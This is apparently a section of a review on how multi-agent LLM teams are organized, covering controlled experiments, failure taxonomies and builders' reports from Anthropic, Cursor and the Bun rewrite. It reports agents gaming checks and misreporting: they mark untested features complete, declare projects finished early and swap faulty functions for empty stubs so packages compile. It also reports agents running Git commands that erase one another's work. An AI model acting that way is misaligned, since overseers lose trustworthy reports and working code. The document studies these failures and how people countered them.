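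In Wang and colleagues' flat teams, all the agents discussed every question. In the company structure, executives could leave most agents out of easy questions, so some of its advantage may come from involving fewer agents. The form of the answers may also affect the scores. On SQuAD 2.0, a test of finding short answers in a passage, GPT-5 mini scored 31 out of 100 alone and 63 in the company structure. The scoring counts how many words match the reference answer, so a correct answer inside a long sentence loses points.

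Such details can greatly affect a team's results. In *MASLab* (2025), errors in the format of replies caused 57% of one team system's failures on a set of mathematics problems. People can usually understand a badly filled-in form, but a program that expects an exact format may be unable to use a reply that departs from it.

### When a manager can only ask for changes

Agachan and colleagues traced the difference between their teams to revision. The first drafts written under a powerful manager were indistinguishable from the other teams' reports. The finished reports were not longer, but they had 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". The score for clear writing was about 0.14 points lower for each time the manager sent work back.

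They conclude that authority improves work when the manager can verify it and harms work when the manager can only give feedback. Their data support the claim about harm better than the claim about improvement. The manager could easily verify only the laptop's technical details, and both versions already got nearly all of these right, so the experiment had little room to show an improvement.

There are other reasons for caution. The two versions differed in more than the manager's power to demand revisions, because the manager with more authority also read everything the team had produced, while the other read only the latest piece. The judges were also the same five models that wrote the reports. They may have marked reports down for justified uncertainty, since some of the laptops had as few as five reviews.

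The three studies suggest that a supervising agent is useful if it knows something the workers don't or can easily check their answers. Wang and colleagues' reviewer could compare a short answer with the passage it came from, but a manager reading a recommendation about how to sell laptops has no similar reference. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and it doesn't account for why the flat teams beat the company structure with two of the three models on long stories with a definite answer.

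The best structure can also depend on the model. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, kept the working procedure fixed and changed which agent was accountable for the result. The change mattered only when the procedure passed the final work through that agent, because it then changed which model did the work. The best choice reversed with a different family of models. No team meaningfully beat the strongest single model, though each result came from only ten questions, so one question could move a score by ten percentage points.

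### Which failures resemble human ones?

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied how teams fail, whereas the experiments above mostly compare final scores. Their taxonomy of failures has become a standard reference. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), it draws on more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven systems and sorts failures into 14 types in three groups: bad system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) explains that experts developed the categories by reading the records, and a language model then labeled many more records.

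*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives rates for 13 of these types, which it attributes to its own agents' runs. The table compares eight of them with what people do.

| Failure | Rate | Does it resemble a human failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps already taken | 15.7% | Partly. Colleagues duplicate each other's work, but they seldom redo their own last step without noticing |
| Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% | Partly. People do this too, though often because they want something they won't admit to |
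| Ignoring the task's instructions | 11.8% | Yes. Employees also skip or misread instructions |
| Approving incorrect work | 9.1% | Yes. A reviewer can have the same blind spots as the person who did the work |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Yes. Meetings do this all the time |
| Not asking about something unclear | 6.8% | In its effect, but an employee may be afraid of looking incompetent |
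| Losing track of earlier conversation | 2.8% | Partly. It resembles a change of staff without a handover |
| Withholding relevant information | 0.8% | Yes, especially where colleagues compete |

The last row is relevant to the argument between Dai and Wentworth about selfishness, because withholding information is one of the clearest signs of conflicting interests. The agents rarely withheld information in these runs but still failed in many other ways, which supports Wentworth. However, the true rate of withholding may be higher, because a missing fact is easy to overlook when reading a log.

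Agents can also give in to a group, even without the wish to be liked that seemed to sway people in Gerard's experiment. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which one agent's correct minority opinion disappeared after the others criticized it. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident forecast without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A large office can make the same mistake when each department assumes the one before it did the research.

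Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models won't be enough and that a flawed structure can make a group of capable individuals fail. But their attempts to improve the structure had limited success. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that in an earlier version of the study, neither clearer roles nor different ways of directing the work were enough to fix the failures.

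A list of failures also can't show what caused them unless we know how often the same behavior occurs in successful runs. Repeating a step, for example, may ruin one task but not another. The later taxonomy in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) has this limitation because it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

### Organizational principles for machines

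In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue that designers should borrow from research on organizations but adapt the lessons to how models behave. For example, an employee's incentives come from a contract and the prospect of rewards, while a model's come from training and the system's design. A rule that works by threatening someone's bonus would need a different mechanism in a team of agents.

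They also give a test for deciding whether a principle is worth adopting. Let R be a measure of performance, S the system, H the proposed principle and H₀ the existing one. The principle is constructive for a set of tasks if average performance on them is higher:

average R(S, H) > average R(S, H₀)

This standard is sensible because it doesn't depend on whether the principle came from a successful company. A manager's power to order revisions failed the test on laptop reports, although real managers use that power every day. A designer would also have to repeat the test after changing models, because Chen and colleagues found that the best arrangement reversed between model families.

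One of the paper's examples is medical diagnosis. A designer could divide the work by specialty, as hospitals do, with one agent as the cardiologist and another as the radiologist, or by step, with one agent taking the history and another ordering tests. Dividing by specialty makes it easier to bring in the relevant expert and have several agents debate, while dividing by step makes the path predictable, so an inspector can find where it went wrong.

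Copies of one model gain little from dividing work by profession, so the case for dividing it by step is stronger for them. Xian and colleagues propose a way to choose between such designs, but they don't test either arrangement.

### What short tasks leave out

A single agent in Kim and colleagues' experiments finished in about seven turns. Firms take much longer to develop most of the features described in earlier sections, including knowledge of who knows what, agreed definitions and routines for recurring work.

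Short tests can therefore make teams look worse than they would be in regular use. Suppose agents spend 20,000 tokens agreeing on definitions and interfaces, and this saves 1,000 tokens on each later task. They recover the 20,000 tokens after 20 later tasks, but a test that ends after the first task counts the tokens spent and none of the savings. Shah's hopes for elaborate protocols depend on savings of this kind.

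Changing goals, as in Valentine and colleagues' ambulance project, could have the opposite effect. A single agent that has read the whole project can apply a new goal to everything it does next. An orchestrator has to work out which subtasks relied on the old goal, and some of the workers that completed them may no longer be running. But a long project may not fit into one agent's context, and someone then has to split it even if splitting works poorly.

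*From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, a system with many of the features that short tests can't assess. Its agents are hired, have their performance reviewed and can be dismissed. After each project, they discuss what went wrong and update the company's written procedures. The system completed 84.67% of the work on a set of software projects, about 15 percentage points more than the best previous system.

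We can't tell much from that score about whether the company's memory helped. The system had one attempt at each project with no earlier examples, and it was compared with systems that differed from it in much more than organization. A better test would give identical teams a long series of related projects and change the client's goal partway through some of them. Half the teams would keep their procedures and notes between projects, and the other half would start each project without them.

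## Reports from large deployments of parallel model workers

Most of what we know about companies' long projects with many agents comes from the people who built the systems. Their accounts can show that an arrangement works at all, and they include practical details that a success rate leaves out. But the builders rarely ran the same project another way for comparison. They also chose which projects to write about, and most of them work for companies that sell AI models or coding tools.

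### A research team for a single question

Anthropic's Research feature answers a user's question by searching the web and other sources. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how an orchestrator shares the search among several subagents. One piece of work goes through these steps:

1. The orchestrator plans the research and saves the plan to a memory outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
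2. It writes each subagent a brief with an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the task.
3. The subagent reads the brief and searches. It can't coordinate with the other subagents, and the orchestrator can't redirect it until it has finished.
4. The subagent returns its findings. If they are long, Anthropic suggests saving them to a file and returning only a reference, so that nothing gets lost when the orchestrator retells them.
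5. The orchestrator combines the findings and either starts more subagents or finishes. Another agent then adds the citations.

This is close to a plain tree with one level of workers. The subagents only read, so they can't damage each other's work, and the orchestrator deals with any contradictions at the end.

The early briefs were too short. When a brief contained little more than an instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Colleagues in one office might have noticed the overlap by talking. Early orchestrators also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic added staffing rules to the prompt. The rules call for one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, and two to four subagents to make a comparison. They allow more than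 ten subagents for complex research.

On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. For example, the multi-agent system could list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent failed because searching one step at a time was too slow.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens. The 90.2% therefore doesn't measure the value of good organization, though teams are still useful because a single agent with a full context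 can't easily use four times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues found no gain from a centralized team on their web research tasks, so the benefit also depends on the questions.

### Cognition's advice against teams

In the same month, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gave the opposite advice in an essay called *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. Its example is a task to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird between green pipes. One agent builds the background and another builds the bird. If the background looks like Super Mario and the bird is in a different style, whoever combines them has two pieces that don't match.

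Both agents followed their instructions, but each made choices that the instructions didn't cover, as the Lucent developers did when their specifications left gaps. Cognition recommended sharing an agent's full history instead of individual messages. The simplest way is to have one agent do all the work in sequence and to condense its history when it gets too long.

The two companies disagree less than the title suggests. Anthropic also warned that teams are a poor fit for work that requires agents to share context or depend on each other, and said that most coding offers fewer truly parallel tasks than research. The orchestrator can resolve contradictory findings when it reads them, but contradictory design choices affect everything that other agents build on them. Within eight months, however, Anthropic and the code editor company Cursor had both reported large programming projects by many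 agents.

### Engineers who forget every shift

Even a single agent has to hand work over when a project doesn't fit into one session. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025) compares this to a project whose engineers work in shifts, each remembering nothing of the previous shift. ericfode's summary of the post, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists what went wrong. Some agents attempted too much at once and ran out of context, leaving broken code without notes. Later agents saw that much of the work existed and declared the project finished. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them properly.

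Anthropic's solution starts with an "initializer" session. According to panqiwei's *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, it writes a setup script, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features. Each later session does the following:

1. It reads the progress file and the history of changes.
2. It picks one feature from the list and builds it.
3. It tests the feature in a web browser.
4. It saves the code and records on the list whether the feature passes.

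In the feature list, a session may change only the mark that shows whether a feature passes, so it can't make the project easier by rewriting the goal. The list also shows each session what to do next, which Ought's relay players had to work out from long notes.

flyingpenguin's *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents* objects that shift workers are equals, while the initializer decides what counts as done and what the others may not do. The objection matters because a missing feature is hard to recover. If the initializer leaves something important off the list, hundreds of careful sessions can complete every item and still build the wrong product.

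Some of these arrangements made up for weaknesses of a particular model. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that Anthropic added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it approached its context limit. For Claude Opus 4.5, condensing the conversation was enough, according to Frontier Systems' *Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic*, an interview with one of the engineers. ericfode's *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development* reports that Claude 4.6 could work coherently for more than two hours in one session, which reduced the need to split the work. A team that keeps its old procedures after switching to a newer model may therefore be doing unnecessary work.

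### Sixteen agents without a manager

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The copies had no orchestrator and coordinated through a shared repository, which stores code and the history of every change to it.

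Each agent began a session with no memory of earlier ones. It read a general prompt and the progress files that other sessions had left, then chose a task, usually the most obvious one. To claim the task, it saved a small text file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the software that manages the repository, accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to choose again. After claiming a task, an agent worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, sent the result back and deleted its claim. Edits often conflicted, and the agent doing the merging resolved the conflicts.

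The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and almost $20,000, or about $10 per session. Each session produced about 70,000 tokens on average, roughly the length of a short novel. The workers kept no state between sessions, but each could do far more thinking in a session than Ought's workers could in fifteen minutes.

The agents worked well in parallel while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could take a different one. They got stuck compiling the Linux kernel, which was one giant task. All the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

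Carlini found a way to split the task by using GCC, an established compiler that he could trust:

1. A program compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files that Claude's compiler had handled.
3. If it failed, the program compiled some of those files again with GCC to narrow down the source of the problem.

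Agents could then fix different bugs in different files. But some pairs of files worked separately and failed together, and finding those pairs required another technique.

A person found this split after the agents had failed to make progress without it, which fits Wentworth's view that good interfaces are scarce. The split also required an existing correct compiler. The town in the bridge example has no existing correct answer whose parts it could replace with workers' contributions one at a time.

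The compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of most test suites. But it used GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and its output ran less efficiently than GCC's with all optimizations turned off. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who compared the compiler to a competent textbook implementation that a strong undergraduate team might write. Compilers are a standard subject in computer science, so the agents probably shared many design ideas from training that would need to be spelled out in a more unusual project.

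### What Cursor tried and dropped

In January 2026, Wilson Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of Cursor's agents had spent close to a week building a web browser of more than a million lines of code. *Towards self-driving codebases*, also by Lin, gives a fuller history of the failed attempts.

| Arrangement | What happened |
|---|---|
| One agent following a detailed plan | It lost track and declared success too early |
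| Equal agents that claimed tasks in one shared file | Twenty agents did the work of one to three, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file |
| A planner, an executor to carry out the plan, workers and a judge | Everyone waited for the slowest worker, and the plan was slow to change |
| One executor that also planned and supervised continuously | It had too many jobs, and sometimes stopped starting workers or did their work itself |
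| Planners that could appoint further planners, with workers below them | Cursor kept this arrangement |

Carlini's agents also claimed tasks, but each claim was a separate file and Git handled collisions. Cursor's agents all needed the same file, and some failed to release it. The projects and models differed too, so we can't be sure that the way agents claimed tasks explains the different results.

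The agents with equal status also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin thinks they did this because none of them was responsible for the project as a whole, whereas in an office one might attribute the same behavior to workers' worries about their careers.

In the final arrangement, a planner at the top is responsible for the entire goal and writes no code. It can pass part of the goal to another planner, which can do the same. A worker starts with a task from one of the planners and its own copy of the code. It has no information about the wider system and can't contact other agents. When it finishes, it submits its code and a written handoff, which the system sends to the planner that requested the work.

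This resembles a plain tree, except that the handoff includes the worker's concerns, unexpected findings and any departures from the task, as well as an answer. In the bridge example, worker C1 could have used a handoff to mention the ambulance station without being asked. Workers also affect each other through the code, since each new task starts from what others have already changed.

At this stage, the workers themselves settled conflicts between their edits. Lin had tried an "integrator" agent that checked and merged all the work, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it. He also stopped requiring every change to be error-free. Under that rule, a single typo could halt the system because agents abandoned their own tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Lin preferred a small, steady rate of errors and a cleanup before release.

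That approach suits errors that show up when someone runs the code. Worker B's assumption about how long a repair lasts wouldn't crash anything, so a final cleanup might easily miss it.

The agents also magnified weaknesses in the original instructions. Told to implement the specifications for web browsers, they spent time on features that hardly anyone uses. An early version's design couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blamed on his own specification. Cursor never meant the browser for outside use, and Lin later wrote that it fell far short of polished software.

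### A second attempt with the same models

Cursor's next report, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026), comes closer to a controlled comparison. Cursor tested the old system against a redesigned one, with the same models and time limit. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a database program, from its 835-page manual, without the original code or the internet. Cursor then graded the results with a test suite that the agents hadn't been told about.

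After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new system eventually passed them all. The table shows how the runs with Grok 4.5 differed.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Changes saved in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Conflicting edits | More than 70,000 before Cursor paused the run at about two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
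| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages of code | 54, including three for SQL, the database's query language | 9 |

The old system looked far busier but achieved less, so the number of changes is a poor measure of progress. Willison (2026) notes in *71 posts tagged "agentic-engineering"* that a large group of agents made 29,684 changes in the first three weeks of work on a tool that imitates Amazon's cloud services. That figure shows the project's scale but doesn't measure how much of the work was useful.

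Cursor made several changes to reduce conflict:

- Planners now make design decisions themselves and must ensure that no two branches decide the same question. Under the old system, planners that didn't know about each other sometimes built the same component twice.
- Agents record decisions in shared documents, and the code links to them. If planners contradict each other, another agent merges the documents.
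- A neutral agent settles conflicting edits. Workers had tended to overwrite the other change or give up their own, which undercuts Lin's claim in January that they could handle conflicts themselves.
- An agent may change central code outside its task if it leaves a comment explaining why. Other agents find the comment when their own code stops working.
- Every agent starts with a "Field Guide", a set of notes that the agents write and edit themselves, within a limit on its length.

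The limit on the guide guards against the kind of growing notes that slowed Ought's players. The programmer kiankyars (2026), who built a version of SQLite with a small group of agents, considered shared notes part of the working system, but the project's documentation became enormous.

Cursor introduced all these changes together, so the comparison can't show which helped. Lin suspects review helped a lot. Some reviewers saw the worker's whole history, others only its output or only the code, and some used a different model. This fits the earlier evidence that checkers are more useful when their errors are less alike, but Cursor didn't report results without the reviewers.

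The published comparison also leaves out one of the failures. Lin had wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, but it went into "runaway spirals" and he had no time to adjust its prompts, so he used GPT-5.5 instead. The results therefore cover only models that the new system could manage.

Cursor also found that a cheap model can do most of the work once a strong one has planned it. Workers cost $9,373 when GPT-5.5 filled both roles, but only $411 when Claude Opus 4.8 planned and Composer 2.5, Cursor's own cheaper model, did the rest. Cursor therefore has a commercial interest in this finding. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one. Cursor didn't test a cheap planner with expensive workers, so its results don't contradict theirs.

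Speed also caused problems. Cursor built its own version of Git because the new system could save about 1,000 changes per second at its peak. Anthropic also moved to an in-house system after the number of changes its teams merged each day grew more than tenfold.

### One engineer and 64 agents

Few of these accounts describe in detail what the people did, but *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) does. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Sumner wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors before a program runs. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was writing about his employer's model.

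The work was unusually easy to divide because Bun already existed as 1,448 Zig files, each of which needed an equivalent in Rust. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers had separate contexts, but all the agents followed the same guide to translating Zig into Rust.

At the peak, 64 agents were working at once, and they finished in 11 days at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner's own part was as follows:

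- He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, which became the guide. He then read it over.
- He tried the procedure on three files before running it on all of them.
- He watched the agents' output for most of the 11 days. When he saw a recurring mistake, he had Claude change the procedure instead of correcting the code by hand.
- He made sure that the tests were really running, and he decided when to adopt the new version.

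About two minutes into the full run, agents that shared a folder began using Git commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished work. These commands are safe for a programmer working alone. Sumner had Claude forbid the commands and divided the agents among four copies of the code. Ought had warned of this kind of interference when it objected to having all its workers share one computer.

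Later, Sumner asked for all the packages to compile, and the agents did this by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins. The Lucent tester who typed the word "blank" had also followed an instruction too literally. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

He couldn't have checked everything himself, since reading a million lines at one line per second would take about 35 eight-hour days. He read many of the files side by side with the originals, and otherwise checked whether the reviewers were catching differences. This practical version of scalable oversight depended on a test suite with about a million separate checks, which Bun's developers had written before the project began.

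Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code, which confirms that Anthropic uses the new version in a real product. Sumner's estimate that three engineers would have needed a year is harder to confirm, because no such team attempted the work.

The tests and reviewers still missed 19 known faults, which the developers have since fixed. One was a temporary limit in the new code, marked with a comment that a later phase would supply the proper value. That never happened, so the number of file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. Nobody had the job of acting on the comment. Cursor's handoffs reduce this risk by sending such remarks to the planner that set the task.

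### Work without an automatic test

Most agents in everyday use have much less freedom than the ones in these large projects, so the projects are a poor guide to what companies usually trust agents to do. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* cites research from late 2025, now about a year old, in which 68% of agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

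The large programming projects could also use tests to find mistakes, an option that many other kinds of work lack. Carlini spent most of his effort on tests and feedback, and warned that unless the tests were nearly perfect, Claude would solve the wrong problem. Anthropic's research system couldn't rely on such tests, because reports seldom have a single correct answer. Its developers had a model grade each report for accuracy, completeness and source quality, but they also asked people to try the system.

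Those people noticed that the agents consistently chose websites designed to rank highly in search results over more authoritative sources, such as academic papers and personal blogs. Adding more subagents with the same bias wouldn't have exposed the problem. Anthropic added advice about sources to the prompts, which helped correct it in every subagent at once.
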